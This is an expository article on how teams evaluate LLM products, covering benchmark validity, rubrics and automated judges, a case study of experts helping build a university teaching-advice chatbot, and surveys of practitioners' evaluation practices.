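# How Evaluation of LLM Products Changes Over a Project: Shifting Criteria and Limited Expert Time

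## What does it mean to evaluate an LLM product?

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that generates text in reply to text. Most people use one through a product, such as an assistant that answers employees' questions about company policy, a tool that turns a recorded consultation into clinical notes, or a website that writes mathematics stories for schoolchildren. The product's makers combine the model with written instructions (the prompt), an interface, and often a search step that fetches documents for the model to draw on (retrieval). Product evaluation means judging how well this whole system does the job its makers built it for. Small faults can matter a great deal. A software engineer interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), a study of 19 people who build LLM products, said that one wrong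 word in clinical notes can negate the rest of the report.

### Why a benchmark score is weak evidence about a product

Public comparisons of models rest mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school word problems, and a model scores a point when its final answer matches the stored one. Researchers treat the total as a sign of mathematical reasoning, which is a broader ability than solving word problems. Construct validity is how well a score supports such an inference. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks for construct validity. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In one of the paper's examples, exams that ban calculators use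 convenient numbers, so a high score does not predict how a model handles awkward ones.

Even a sound benchmark measures a model only under test conditions, which can differ from those in a product. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven systems through the API, which software developers use, and through the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chat products. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and the ranking of systems also changed. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API but trailed it slightly in the chat product. Adding publicly circulated versions of the products' hidden prompts to the API requests barely changed the accuracy gap. The companies do not disclose which model versions they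 use in the API and the chat products, so some of the gap may come from differences between model versions.

The gap can be wider for agents, systems in which a model uses tools to carry out work over many steps. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their core business. The model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in one agent product, Claude Code, and 53.45 in another, Codex. Scores also ranged from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources, so the overall average would have been a poor guide for a human resources department choosing a product.

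An LLM product's performance also depends on how people use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave three models ten written medical scenarios. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who consulted the same models about the same scenarios did so in fewer than 34.5%. A control group, most of whom used internet search or their own knowledge, did better. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Neither exam questions on the same conditions nor conversations with LLM-simulated patients predicted the failure. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may get more information from their users, but only a test with users could establish that.

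Benchmarks still help a team draw up a shortlist of models. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed practitioners, several of whom consulted public leaderboards for this purpose. None ran a full benchmark suite on a finished product, and one called such suites "bordering on useless" for that. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out that each organisation instead ends up building its own tests from scratch, which duplicates effort and makes products hard to compare.

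### Construct, measurement, metric, criterion

Suppose the team behind the company-policy assistant wants its answers to be helpful. Helpfulness is a construct, meaning a quality that the team wants to assess but nobody can observe directly. The team asks employees to rate each answer from 1 (no use) to 5 (solved my problem), and those ratings are a measurement. A metric is a number calculated from such data by a fixed rule. Here the metric is the mean rating, which is 3.9 for ten answers rated 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2. A criterion is the standard for counting a result as good. If the team requires a mean of at least 4.0 for release, the assistant does not meet the criterion and stays in testing.

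A criterion can also apply to a single answer, for instance "the answer gives the deadline for claims". A rubric is a written set of such criteria, with instructions for applying them.

van der Maden and colleagues separate the four terms because teams get stuck at different points. One difficulty in their interviews was not knowing whether a score of 40% was good or bad, and that is a metric without a criterion. A better metric would not have helped. Trouble can also start further up. A satisfaction rating and a record of whether the employee's claim went through both pass for measurements of helpfulness, yet a friendly wrong answer may do well on one and badly on the other.

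Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a similar sequence from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure concepts like democracy or ideology. A team starts with a broad concept, narrows it to an explicit definition, builds an instrument from that definition, and then takes measurements. Keeping the definition separate from the instrument lets people without technical training debate what to measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues add that an instrument that proved valid in one context needs to be checked again in the next. For example, ratings that worked for questions about expenses might fail for questions about sick leave, where employees could rate sympathetic answers above accurate ones.

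### Who or what can judge an answer

Developers are the most readily available judges of an LLM product. They can do an informal check, which practitioners call a "vibe check", by typing in questions and forming an impression of the answers. This takes minutes and exposes serious faults before anyone has designed a test. Of the 27 AI product companies that Lu and colleagues surveyed, 70.4% relied on developers who tested as a side task. But developers may lack knowledge of the product's subject. A programmer who has never taught a class, for example, may not notice that well-written teaching advice is bad. Informal checks are also hard to pass on to a colleague, since few of the practitioners who described them to van der Maden and colleagues could explain clearly what they did.

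Users know things about their own needs that no developer can guess. One interviewee in the same study recalled sessions in which the technical staff saw a bug but the user was delighted because the system had done what the user wanted. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are an easy way to collect users' views, but they provide little information. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes such feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems, with reasons rarely attached. In legal research, an answer can go wrong in several specific ways, and a thumbs-down does not identify which. A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare what happens, measure real outcomes but need plenty of traffic and days or weeks to run. Users are also poor judges of correctness in subjects they do not know. One participant in the medical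 study relied on a model because it "seemed pretty confident".

That last gap is the reason for bringing in domain experts, specialists in the product's subject such as teachers, lawyers or clinicians. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a framework for documenting evaluations, notes that experts can judge more reliably than non-experts but cost more and take longer, and that their view may differ from that of the intended users. Teams also have to decide who counts as the right expert. For spotting text that demeans a social group, Wallach and colleagues compare three options: sociolinguists, who know the linguistic patterns; members of the group, who know the experience; and crowdworkers, who are probably cheapest and may need more training. Time is usually the tightest limit. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues,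 2026) follows a university project to build a teaching-advice chatbot over 12 weeks. The project's developers concluded that relying on experts alone would be too slow and too costly.

A code check is a short program that passes or fails an output on something exact, such as its length, its format, or whether a refund now exists in the database. It costs almost nothing to run, gives the same result every time, and makes the cause of a failure easy to find. But it also rejects good answers that its author did not foresee. On one research benchmark, a check expected 96.124991… and marked 96.12 wrong. The model's score rose from 42% to 95% after a researcher at Anthropic found this and other faults and the team moved the model to a less restrictive setup.

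An automated judge is an LLM that grades another system's outputs against a rubric. It can do some of the grading that code checks cannot do and that people would otherwise have to. It can grade free text and get through thousands of answers overnight. It costs more than code checks, its verdicts can vary, and a team can learn how far to trust it only by comparing it with human graders. The judge may also share the product's blind spots if both use models from the same family. *Grading the Grader* (2026), a study of a data-analysis agent, raises this possibility about its own setup.

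That study used code to locate the answer, a lenient LLM grader to allow for differences in format, and people to inspect and calibrate the results. A quick human review of short snippets agreed with the final human label 89% of the time. Anthropic's developer documentation relies more on automation, recommending many automatically graded cases over fewer hand-graded ones, even at some loss of quality. This is sensible when the judge's errors are small and scattered, but adding cases won't reveal a kind of fault that the judge overlooks every time.

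### How an automated judge works

For each case, a program sends the judge model a single text containing the grading instructions, the rubric, the user's question, any source document, and the product's output. The judge model generates a verdict, usually with reasons. The program then extracts the verdicts and adds them up.

In an invented example, an employee asks the policy assistant whether they can claim dinner on a two-night work trip to Lyon. The policy allows up to €40 per evening meal on overnight trips, provided the employee claims within 30 days of returning and includes an itemised receipt. The assistant answers, "Yes, you can claim up to €40 for each evening meal. Send in your claim within 30 days of getting back." An answer must meet all three criteria in the rubric.

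| Criterion | Verdict | Reason the judge generates |
|---|---|---|
| Every statement agrees with the policy text | Pass | The amount and the deadline both match |
| The answer includes every condition for payment | Fail | The itemised receipt is missing |
| The answer makes clear what to do next | Pass | It tells the employee to send in a claim |

The overall result is a fail, on an answer that most developers would wave through in an informal check.

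*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, calls yes-or-no criteria like these atomic. An analytic rubric would instead score accuracy, completeness and clarity separately on a scale, and a holistic one would ask for a single overall grade. Atomic criteria make a failure easy to locate, but they suit qualities that can be broken into separate facts, which is harder to do for tone than for completeness.

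The judge's verdict depends heavily on how the criteria are worded. If the second criterion read "the answer is complete", the judge might pass the same output. The technical lead of the teaching-chatbot project told Szymanski and colleagues that scores could shift whenever the team added something to the judge's prompt, even with the model's randomness set to zero. Without a justification, he or she said, the judge was "kind of a black box". Anthropic suggests grading each quality in a separate request and letting the judge return "Unknown" when it lacks information. Even with both measures, if the finance office also rejects claims for alcohol and the rubric leaves that out, the judge has no basis for failing an answer that doesn't mention it. People who grade outputs often notice such omissions and revise their criteria, which researchers call criteria drift.

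### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over

A conventional software test specifies an input and the output the software must return. A function that adds 2 and 2 should always return 4, and if it stops doing so, someone has broken the code.

An LLM product may answer the same question differently each time, because the model normally selects its words partly at random. Wang and colleagues ran each benchmark item five times. In the chat products, two runs on the same item were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, and most of the disagreements were on questions with a definite correct answer. What counts as passing depends on the use. If a product succeeds with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, it succeeds on all of *k* runs with probability *p*^*k* and at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In Anthropic's example, *p* = 0.75 and *k* = 3, so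 the chance of three successes is about 42%. The chance of at least one is about 98%. A programmer who can throw away bad attempts may be content with one success in three, but an employee who asks once and acts on the answer needs consistency.

Many different answers can also be acceptable. The assistant could answer the Lyon question correctly in one sentence or five, with the receipt mentioned first or last, and a test for identical text would reject nearly all of these correct answers. Sometimes an unexpected answer is better than the expected one. In a simulated flight-booking task, the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the intended solution, but it failed the test as written.

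Often no reference answer exists. Teams that trained their own models could set aside some of the training data, including the correct answers, for testing. Teams that rent a general-purpose model must, as van der Maden and colleagues describe, create test data from scratch, for qualities on which reasonable users disagree. Gold-standard data, meaning examples that experts write or approve, partly fills this gap but takes experts' time. Teams still use regression sets, a practice from ordinary software in which they rerun a fixed collection of cases after every change to see whether anything got worse. With an LLM, however, a new failure may be due to chance, while in ordinary software it would almost always be a fault.

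### What kinds of evidence exist

Knowledge of how teams actually do this work comes from several kinds of study, with different blind spots.

In an ethnography, a researcher joins a group and records what it does. In the teaching-chatbot study, the first author sat in on meetings, read the team's messages and logged 70.8 hours of observation between June and August 2025. This method records decisions as people make them, including abandoned plans and workarounds that they later forget or describe more neatly. Its drawback is limited breadth. The study followed three developers at one university for 12 weeks and ended before deployment, and the observer was also a member of the team.

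Interviews can cover more workplaces. The 19 practitioners in *Results-Actionability Gap* worked in health care, law, education and other sectors, at organisations ranging from tiny start-ups to very large companies. Researchers can learn people's reasons from interviews, but they hear only what people say they do, which may differ from what they actually do. Recruiting through professional networks may also have missed teams that had given up on formal evaluation.

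Survey estimates of how common a practice is are only as reliable as their samples. In the survey by Lu and colleagues, the 25.9% of companies without explicit evaluation criteria were seven out of 27, so one company more or less would change the figure by 3.7 points. An earlier survey of people who work on text generation found that 77% evaluated mainly to report results in academic papers, but most of the respondents were academics.

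Laboratory user studies can show cause and effect. Bean, Payne and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 people to use a model or to a control group, so differences between the groups are unlikely to come from which people chose which tool. But the participants were imagining an illness from a written scenario, and someone in real pain may describe symptoms more fully or less fully.

Production case studies, which companies publish about their own products, are the main source of information about systems with real customers and deadlines. For example, Anthropic reports that the video-editing company Descript moved from manual grading to automated judges with periodic human checks. These case studies give working detail that outsiders could not otherwise get. But the company chooses what to report, has a commercial interest in looking good, and seldom has a comparison group, so a case study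 can show that a method is workable without showing that it beat the alternatives.

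## How did evaluation change during one closely observed project?

This section follows the ethnography of the teaching chatbot in order, because the team made several of its decisions about evaluation in response to a plan that had just failed. The chatbot, which Szymanski and colleagues call InstructAI, originated at the teaching and learning centre of a private American university, where experienced educators work as consultants, advising individual faculty members on their teaching. The centre wanted a chatbot that could give the same kind of advice on demand.

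### The team and its observer

The three developers were a project manager who specialised in user experience, a technical lead and a software engineer. A scholar of teaching at the centre set the project's goals and met the developers twice a week. When the observation began, the developers had interviewed consultants and run a workshop to sketch possible features. They were about to train a model and needed a way to tell whether it gave good advice.

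The study's first author observed the project from inside the team and, towards the end, interviewed the developers and several experts. This insider role had drawbacks. The first author had already done research on bringing domain experts into LLM evaluation, sometimes helped to run the expert sessions, and led the analysis without formally checking whether a second person would sort the notes the same way. Experts may also have been more polite to a team member than to a stranger. All the experts worked with the same university. The study is good evidence of what this team did and why, but it ended before deployment, so it provides no evidence on whether the team's evaluation predicted how useful instructors would find the chatbot.

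### From real consultations to synthetic ones

The developers began by looking for gold-standard data, in this case conversations in which a consultant handles an instructor's problem well. They planned to use these conversations as examples for fine-tuning (further training an existing model on the behaviour a team wants) and as references for judging the chatbot's replies.

The centre held consultations every day, so the team first considered recording them. The developers learned that recording could change what people said, discourage faculty members from coming, and damage the trust that consultations depend on. Asking for consent would also have made extra work for a centre that saw no direct benefit. The project manager decided not to press the centre for recordings. One consultant later said in an interview that faculty members sometimes come "in a place of vulnerability" and need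 help that won't jeopardise their careers. A teaching chatbot will presumably get some questions of that kind, but the data the team collected afterwards probably included nothing similar.

Next, the developers and a few people with classroom experience held staged consultations with a teaching expert and recorded them. Time and scheduling limited the consultations to four participants. The transcripts were full of hesitations and short filler replies that somebody had to edit out, and people talking to a consultant did not sound much like people typing to a chatbot.

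The developers then swapped the roles by building a simulator in which an LLM played an instructor and a human expert typed the consultant's replies. The LLM asked an opening question about teaching and followed up on the expert's answer. Eighteen experts, working in their own time for hourly pay, produced more than 130 dialogues, about seven each. The software engineer preferred this to transcripts because the dialogues needed less cleaning and people might write more in a chat. The experts were less satisfied, and said that short typed replies left out much of the reasoning behind their advice.

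The team used an automated judge to check whether the simulated instructor asked realistic questions. A team member wrote the judge's criteria, which covered relevance to teaching, depth, context and the breadth of instructors' concerns. The scores ranged from good to excellent, but an expert who worked with the simulator found that it kept raising the same problems. Both findings can be right if the judge graded one dialogue at a time, because each question could look thoughtful while the whole collection covered only a few situations. Listing and counting the topics across all 130 dialogues would have been a better check of breadth.

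The team decided that the experts' dialogues were useful for evaluation but too few and too similar for fine-tuning. It had an LLM generate synthetic dialogues modelled on them, expanding the dataset to 1,000. Nobody had time to check the synthetic dialogues directly, so the developers looked only at the fine-tuned model's output.

That shortcut is defensible because instructors would read the chatbot's replies, and serious faults in the training data should show up there. But when a reply is bad, the team can't tell whether the synthetic dialogues, the original model or the prompt caused it, and each needs a different repair. Any repetition in the simulator's dialogues would also carry over to the chatbot, since there were seven or eight synthetic dialogues for every one an expert wrote. A consultant could have spent five minutes on each of 50 synthetic dialogues in a little over four hours,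 which was affordable for a team already paying experts by the hour.

A chatbot trained on imitations of the experts' dialogues will tend to resemble them, so comparing its replies with those same dialogues makes it look better than it is. A team that wants to use expert dialogues for both training and evaluation has to reserve some for comparison before it generates imitations of the rest.

### What taking part was like for the experts

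The repetition tired people quickly. One expert aimed for sittings of 15 to 20 minutes and got through only two or three conversations before the problems began to recur. At that pace, the 130 dialogues would have taken about 11 to 22 hours in total, or roughly an hour per expert. This is a crude estimate from one person's account, and some experts surely wrote more than others, but it suggests that monotony was a bigger problem than the number of hours. The same expert thought that speaking instead of typing would hold people's attention longer because it would be closer to a real consultation.

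This expert picked the more interesting or unusual scenarios to stay engaged with a dull task. If others did the same, the collection would have too many odd problems and too few of the ordinary ones that instructors probably ask about most.

The experts took part because they were paid and had some time, and many were curious about AI. One wanted to be able to recommend the tool to faculty members and truthfully claim to know its designers. Another, who reported often being the most sceptical person in the room, was glad that the team wanted a range of opinions. The scholar who set the project's goals did not use AI and had been reluctant at first. Taking part was more work than expected, but the time "felt well spent".

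Trust in the university was a recurring theme in these accounts. The experts shared their colleagues' aims and said they would have been less comfortable giving their expertise to a commercial project. A company could therefore find the same people harder to recruit at the same hourly rate. The interviews also leave out anyone who declined to take part, so they probably overstate how willing experts are.

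Even these willing participants worried about where their knowledge would go. One said of the simulator, "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks", and described the developers as trying to take his or her job. Most of the experts doubted that a chatbot could replace them, since much of a consultation depends on confidentiality and personal judgement. An expert with those doubts could still object to losing control of techniques that took years to develop. In this project, an expert's typed reply could become the pattern for several synthetic dialogues, which were then used to train a model. After that, nobody could identify the expert's contribution or easily remove it.

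Szymanski and colleagues say the team used the data only in approved ways. They recommend going further, with consent forms that specify whether material is for training, evaluation or deployment, and agreements that can restrict it to one organisation. They also suggest crediting experts for their contributions and letting them review synthetic examples. Separating the permissions seems especially useful for evaluation, because someone may be willing to grade a chatbot's advice but not to supply examples for training it. A consent form that doesn't separate the two would make that person accept or refuse both.

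### Nine expert-hours on the rubric

The developers wanted experts to set the standards and an automated judge to apply them. They wrote the first draft of the rubric themselves, using online guidance on good teaching consultations. It had criteria for the quality of the advice and the coherence of the conversation, but they soon found it generic. The project manager rated the draft six out of ten and thought expert input could bring it to "probably nine", although nobody measured this.

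The project manager doubted that experts would do the work unless they had a fixed time to concentrate on it, so the team held three workshops. Each lasted 90 minutes and included two paid experts, for a total of nine expert-hours. The team chose experts with different experience, including consultants, researchers who study teaching, and professors.

Each workshop began with a briefing on the project and on how an automated judge works. The experts then read the draft criteria, discussed them, and edited them in a shared document. Next, the developers showed them the chatbot's replies alongside the judge's scores so the experts could see where they disagreed with the judge. Finally, the experts tried the chatbot themselves.

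They mostly made the criteria more descriptive. They clarified the questions the judge had to answer, adjusted the numerical scales, and added context. In an invented example, "Is the advice relevant?" might become "Does the advice take account of the subject, level and class size that the instructor mentioned?" The disagreements with the judge prompted many of these edits. Trying the chatbot exposed some usability problems but led to no major changes in the rubric.

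Szymanski and colleagues attribute the small scale of the changes to the experts being able to edit a criterion but not rerun the judge to see how the edit affected its scores. Without that feedback, small changes of wording were a reasonable choice. One expert asked for a way to test edits live. Another wanted the criteria in advance, because it took time to connect them with his or her own work.

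Other explanations are possible. Starting from the developers' draft may have led the experts to correct its sentences instead of organising the rubric differently. They also read only a limited number of replies, so there was little opportunity for criteria drift. Or the draft may have been better than the developers feared. One way to find out would be to have another pair of experts write a rubric from scratch using the same chatbot replies, then compare the two rubrics.

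Several experts also found it hard to keep track of what they were supposed to be judging. They saw a chatbot reply, the judge's score for it, and the criterion behind the score. Their job was to improve the criterion, but they kept describing what they wanted from the chatbot instead.

It is easy to make the mistake of commenting on the chatbot instead of the rubric. Suppose an instructor asks how to get quiet students to speak, and the chatbot recommends calling on them by name. A consultant might respond, "I'd ask how big the class is first." To improve the rubric, the consultant has to turn this comment into a rule, such as "the reply asks for missing details about the class before giving advice", and then consider whether an LLM would apply the rule as a consultant would. Few teachers have had any practice at that. One expert said it took a while to work out what the group was evaluating,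 and most had never been in a session of this kind.

The sample scores helped most once the judge's explanations appeared beside them, because the experts could then see how it had applied a criterion. A team could also have the experts criticise the chatbot, which comes naturally to them, while a developer writes down each complaint as a possible criterion and asks them whether the wording is right. That would leave more of the nine hours for teaching and take up less with the mechanics of automated judging.

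### Developers take over the scoring

Once the team had a rubric and a fine-tuned model, they asked experts to rate the chatbot's replies, planning to compare these ratings with the judge's. For every conversation, an expert had to read the whole exchange, decide which criteria applied, give a rating and justify it. The task quickly proved too tedious, and the developers took it over.

The developers argued that they had worked closely enough with the experts to know roughly how an expert would apply the criteria, that they were available, and that they could catch obvious errors. The last reason is the strongest, because a programmer can see that the chatbot has ignored a question or contradicted itself. But a programmer might not notice that a technique suited to a seminar of 15 would not work in a lecture for 300, and before the workshops the project manager had said that the developers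 were "not experts in this domain". Szymanski and colleagues report no figures on how often the developers' ratings agreed with the experts'. Having both groups independently rate a few of the same conversations would have given a first indication.

The developers also tried different prompts for the automated judge until its rankings came closer to the experts' and developers' manual ratings. They used the judge to compare InstructAI with a standard GPT model and met regularly to review the results. When InstructAI kept showing a weakness on a criterion, they adjusted its fine-tuning or prompt.

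The developers estimated what experts would say, and the judge's prompt was then adjusted partly to match the developers, so errors could enter at both steps. Suppose that developers agree with experts on a pass-or-fail criterion 85% of the time, and the judge agrees with developers 85% of the time. If the two sets of disagreements are independent, the judge agrees with the experts in about 74.5% of cases (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15). If the disagreements never occur in the same conversation, the figure is 70%. A judge could therefore match the developers' ratings quite well and still disagree with the experts in more than a quarter of conversations.

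### Dropping a criterion that every answer passes

In their meetings, the developers asked which criteria were worth keeping. The technical lead judged a criterion by whether the models scored differently on it: "If most of the scores are perfect, maybe that criterion is not important." In that case, the team would try another one.

This is sound for comparing two models, because a criterion that both pass every time adds nothing to the difference between them. Designers of school tests have long worked on the same principle. ASCD's *Why Standardized Tests Don't Measure Educational Quality* (1999), an article for American educators, explains that questions which about half the students answer correctly spread out the scores most. The variance of a right-or-wrong question is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of correct answers. It is 0.25 when half the students are right, 0.09 when 90%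 are right, and zero when everyone is. Test developers therefore usually discard questions that 80% or more of students get right.

The article goes on to explain that students often do well on a topic because teachers consider it important and spend time on it, so the better a topic is taught, the less likely it is to stay in the test. Such a test can still rank students, but it is a poor way to find out whether schools are teaching what they should. Similarly, a chatbot team that drops every criterion its product reliably meets will end up with a rubric that leaves out the things the product must never get wrong.

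The invented figures below show how this could happen. Each is the number of conversations out of 100 that pass.

| Criterion | Team's chatbot | Comparison model | Team's chatbot after more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advice fits the class the instructor described | 70 | 55 | 78 |
| The reply asks for missing details before advising | 60 | 40 | 66 |
| The reply never suggests revealing a student's private information | 100 | 100 | 92 |

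The privacy criterion needs its own line in the results and its own minimum score, even though it looks useless in the original comparison, where removing it leaves the team's chatbot ahead. After another round of fine-tuning, eight conversations in a hundred contain advice that could harm a student. A team that had removed the criterion would see only the improvements in the other two rows. Keeping it in an overall average would hardly help, because the average of all three rows still rises from 76.7 to 78.7.

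Anthropic handles this by using a separate set of tests for each job. Tests of what an agent can do well should start with a low pass rate, to leave room for improvement. Once the agent passes them nearly every time, they can move to a regression set, where the pass rate should stay close to 100% and a drop means something has broken. The InstructAI developers could likewise have removed a criterion from the comparison once it was met nearly every time, and kept running it after every change.

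Before doing even that, a team should find out why the scores are perfect. The chatbot may be reliable, the test conversations may never raise the issue (a real possibility when a repetitive simulator generates them), or the judge may be unable to detect the fault. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRefine*, describe a case of the last problem at Meta, where they built automated judges for code written by an AI agent. With its original prompt and no correct solution to compare against, one judge passed all 85 code changes in a set, although 13 had failed hidden tests. Engineers who reviewed similar changes with only the same information also missed nearly all the failures. With a rewritten prompt, the judge caught five of the 13, so wording was part of the problem, but the judge also lacked much of the evidence. It may likewise be impossible to tell from a conversation alone whether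 teaching advice works in a classroom. A simple precaution is to write a few replies that clearly break the criterion and see whether the judge fails them.

The technical lead's rule has another weakness when one of the models is the team's own. Scores vary by chance, so if developers try enough criteria, some will show a difference between the models on one batch of conversations but not on the next. Developers who want their product to win may also find the criteria that favour it more meaningful. They can avoid most of this problem by choosing the criteria on one batch and reporting the comparison on another.

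### Testing a tuned judge on fresh ratings

Teams commonly adjust a judge's prompt to match human ratings, and this often works. But agreement with those same ratings does not then prove that the judge is reliable. The developers test each new prompt on the same conversations and keep the one that scores best, and it may score best partly because its wording happens to suit those conversations.

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) studied whether models write less accurate text when given false facts. They needed a judge to rate accuracy from 1 to 5, and used the model DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. They rated 540 texts by hand and repeatedly revised the judge's prompt to bring its scores closer to their own. They also rated 108 texts that they kept out of the tuning. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for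 perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. DeepSeek scored 0.555 on the texts used for tuning and only 0.350 on the others.

Some of that fall may be due to chance, because 108 texts is a small sample. But the researchers also gave the same prompt to Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and two settings of GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of their scores changed by more than 0.05. Kimi K3 went from 0.712 to 0.711. So the tuned prompt was usable, but it was unreliable with the model the researchers had tuned it on. They could not have learned this from the 540 texts alone.

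The choice of judge also affected the answer to their research question. False facts lowered accuracy by 0.177 points when DeepSeek was the judge, but by 0.049 when the judge was Kimi K3, which they trusted more. Kochelka and colleagues warn that a judge can agree fairly well with people overall and still be biased in a way that distorts the comparison of interest. The InstructAI team faced the same risk when it compared its chatbot with a GPT model. If the judge favored one model's style, that bias would look like a difference in the quality of advice. To detect it, the team should include replies from both models in the fresh ratings and calculate the judge's agreement separately for each model.

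Shahidi and colleagues used a stricter procedure when they updated the judge for another coding agent at Meta. They rewrote the prompt using one set of code changes, chose the best version on a second, and tested it on a third that they had not used before. They used people's decisions to accept or abandon each change as the labels. On the 17 recent changes in the final test, the judge's agreement with those decisions, corrected for chance, rose from 0.16 to 0.51. With so few cases, the true gain could be anywhere from nothing to 0.74. The new judge did much worse than the old one on 16 older changes from an earlier version of the agent's workflow.

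That last result matters for InstructAI because its developers used the judge's scores to guide further changes to the chatbot. Each round of fine-tuning could produce replies unlike those on which they had adjusted the judge, so one successful check would not have shown that the judge remained reliable. The most useful new ratings would have come from experts who rated the current chatbot's replies without having seen the judge's scores. The experts would have had to return to the task they had found too tedious, but with far fewer conversations and with the relevant criteria already chosen.

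## How do other teams evaluate, and why do results often change nothing?

The three InstructAI developers controlled the prompt, the fine-tuning and the automated judge, so they could change something when their chatbot scored badly. People in larger organisations often can't make such changes. Interviews and surveys show that other teams use a similar mixture of informal checks, expert advice and automated judges, but that many collect results and then leave the product unchanged.

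### What 19 practitioners said they do

Between February and May 2025, van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people by video for 45 to 60 minutes each. Six were researchers, four were designers, four were software engineers, three were data scientists and two worked in marketing. Most built products on models they accessed through another company's API. The interviewer asked about their current methods, their difficulties, how their approach had changed, and what their organisations made easy or hard. Two members of the study team first labelled three interviews separately and compared their labels. The team then revised the shared list of labels as it worked through the remaining interviews, and identified ten practices.

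| Practice | Practitioners who described it |
|---|---|
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Working with domain experts | 15 |
| Turning vague qualities into criteria | 14 |
| Choosing metrics that the team can use and explain | 14 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
| Holding sessions to agree on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Starting with informal checks | 12 |
| Trying to turn one-off methods into reusable ones | 11 |
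| Arguing for time and money for evaluation | 10 |
| Documenting and sharing methods | 6 |

Each count is the number of people who mentioned a practice in a fairly open conversation, so the seven who did not describe starting with informal checks may still do so. The labels are also broad. "Automated tests" includes looking up a model on a public leaderboard, and only three of the 19 were using an automated judge.

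Informal checks varied widely. The designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same prompt for different characters, read the results aloud to hear whether they sounded like real people, and graded each one in a "gigantic spreadsheet". She still described her method as based on vibes. A data scientist at a large company showed colleagues a flawed prototype so that they would see the errors and start thinking about how to limit them.

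For some people, the informal check was the first step towards a more repeatable one. A data scientist who built tools for law enforcement began by typing in prompts to learn what to look for. He then generated many more answers with different models and settings, and put them in a spreadsheet for users to rate. Van der Maden and colleagues call this progression from impressions to reusable tests the formalisation journey. Most of their interviewees had not completed it. A designer of municipal services was still working "case by case" and hoped that patterns would emerge, and an engineer in health care said his team had not yet formalised its evaluation. Several had looked for ready-made methods and found academic frameworks that nobody had tried in a product, or tools that didn't seem worth the time to learn. Some teams gave up and launched without evaluating.

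### What a thumbs-down can tell a team

User feedback was the most common of the ten practices, but six of the interviewees doubted that thumbs-up buttons and similar signals were much use. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem at Microsoft, where many teams relied on these buttons although very few users pressed them. One practitioner there said the team had no signal to show that it was generating good content.

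A low response rate is a problem even when every response is accurate. Suppose the company-policy assistant gives 1,000 answers in a week, 900 good and 100 bad. If 2% of the people with good answers press thumbs-up and 5% of the people with bad answers press thumbs-down, the team gets 18 positive responses and five negative ones. Approval is 78%, although 90% of the answers were good. The next week, quality stays the same but satisfied users press the button half as often, perhaps because someone has moved it. With nine positive responses and five negative ones, approval falls to 64%, and the developers may spend days looking for a fault that does not exist.

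Some teams add a menu of likely reasons for dissatisfaction, which at least distinguishes wrong answers from rude ones. Others watch people use the product. Many Microsoft teams also count how many users notice a feature, try it and keep what it generates. These counts include people who never press a feedback button, but they also include people who keep a wrong answer because they can't tell it's wrong.

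### Larger surveys, and why they do not add up to a trend

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied agents that already had users. From April to November 2025 they carried out 20 case studies by interviewing development teams, 14 with an agent in production and six with one in a pilot. They also analysed 86 of the 306 responses to an online survey, those that described a system in production or a pilot.

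In 15 of the 20 case studies, the team had no benchmark set for its own product and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Of the other five teams, one had built a set from scratch with expert labels, and four had assembled theirs from material such as logs and support tickets. Teams without a benchmark set had practical reasons. Regulated fields have little public data, and collecting and labelling it could take months. One company adapted its voice agents to each client's tools and local dialogue, so standard tests would not have fitted them. An insurance agent's mistakes might appear only later, as financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment.

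All the survey questions were optional, and only 31 people with deployed agents reported how they checked the agents' work. Of these, 74% used human checking, 52% used automated judges and 42% used fixed rules. The paper's abstract describes the 74% as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure would include a team that mostly used an automated judge and occasionally read a few outputs. Human checking also includes experts approving an agent's action before it happens, which is as much a safeguard in the finished product as a test of it. With 31 answers, sampling error alone means the true share using human checking could be from about 57% to 86%. Pan and colleagues advise against reading their figures as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

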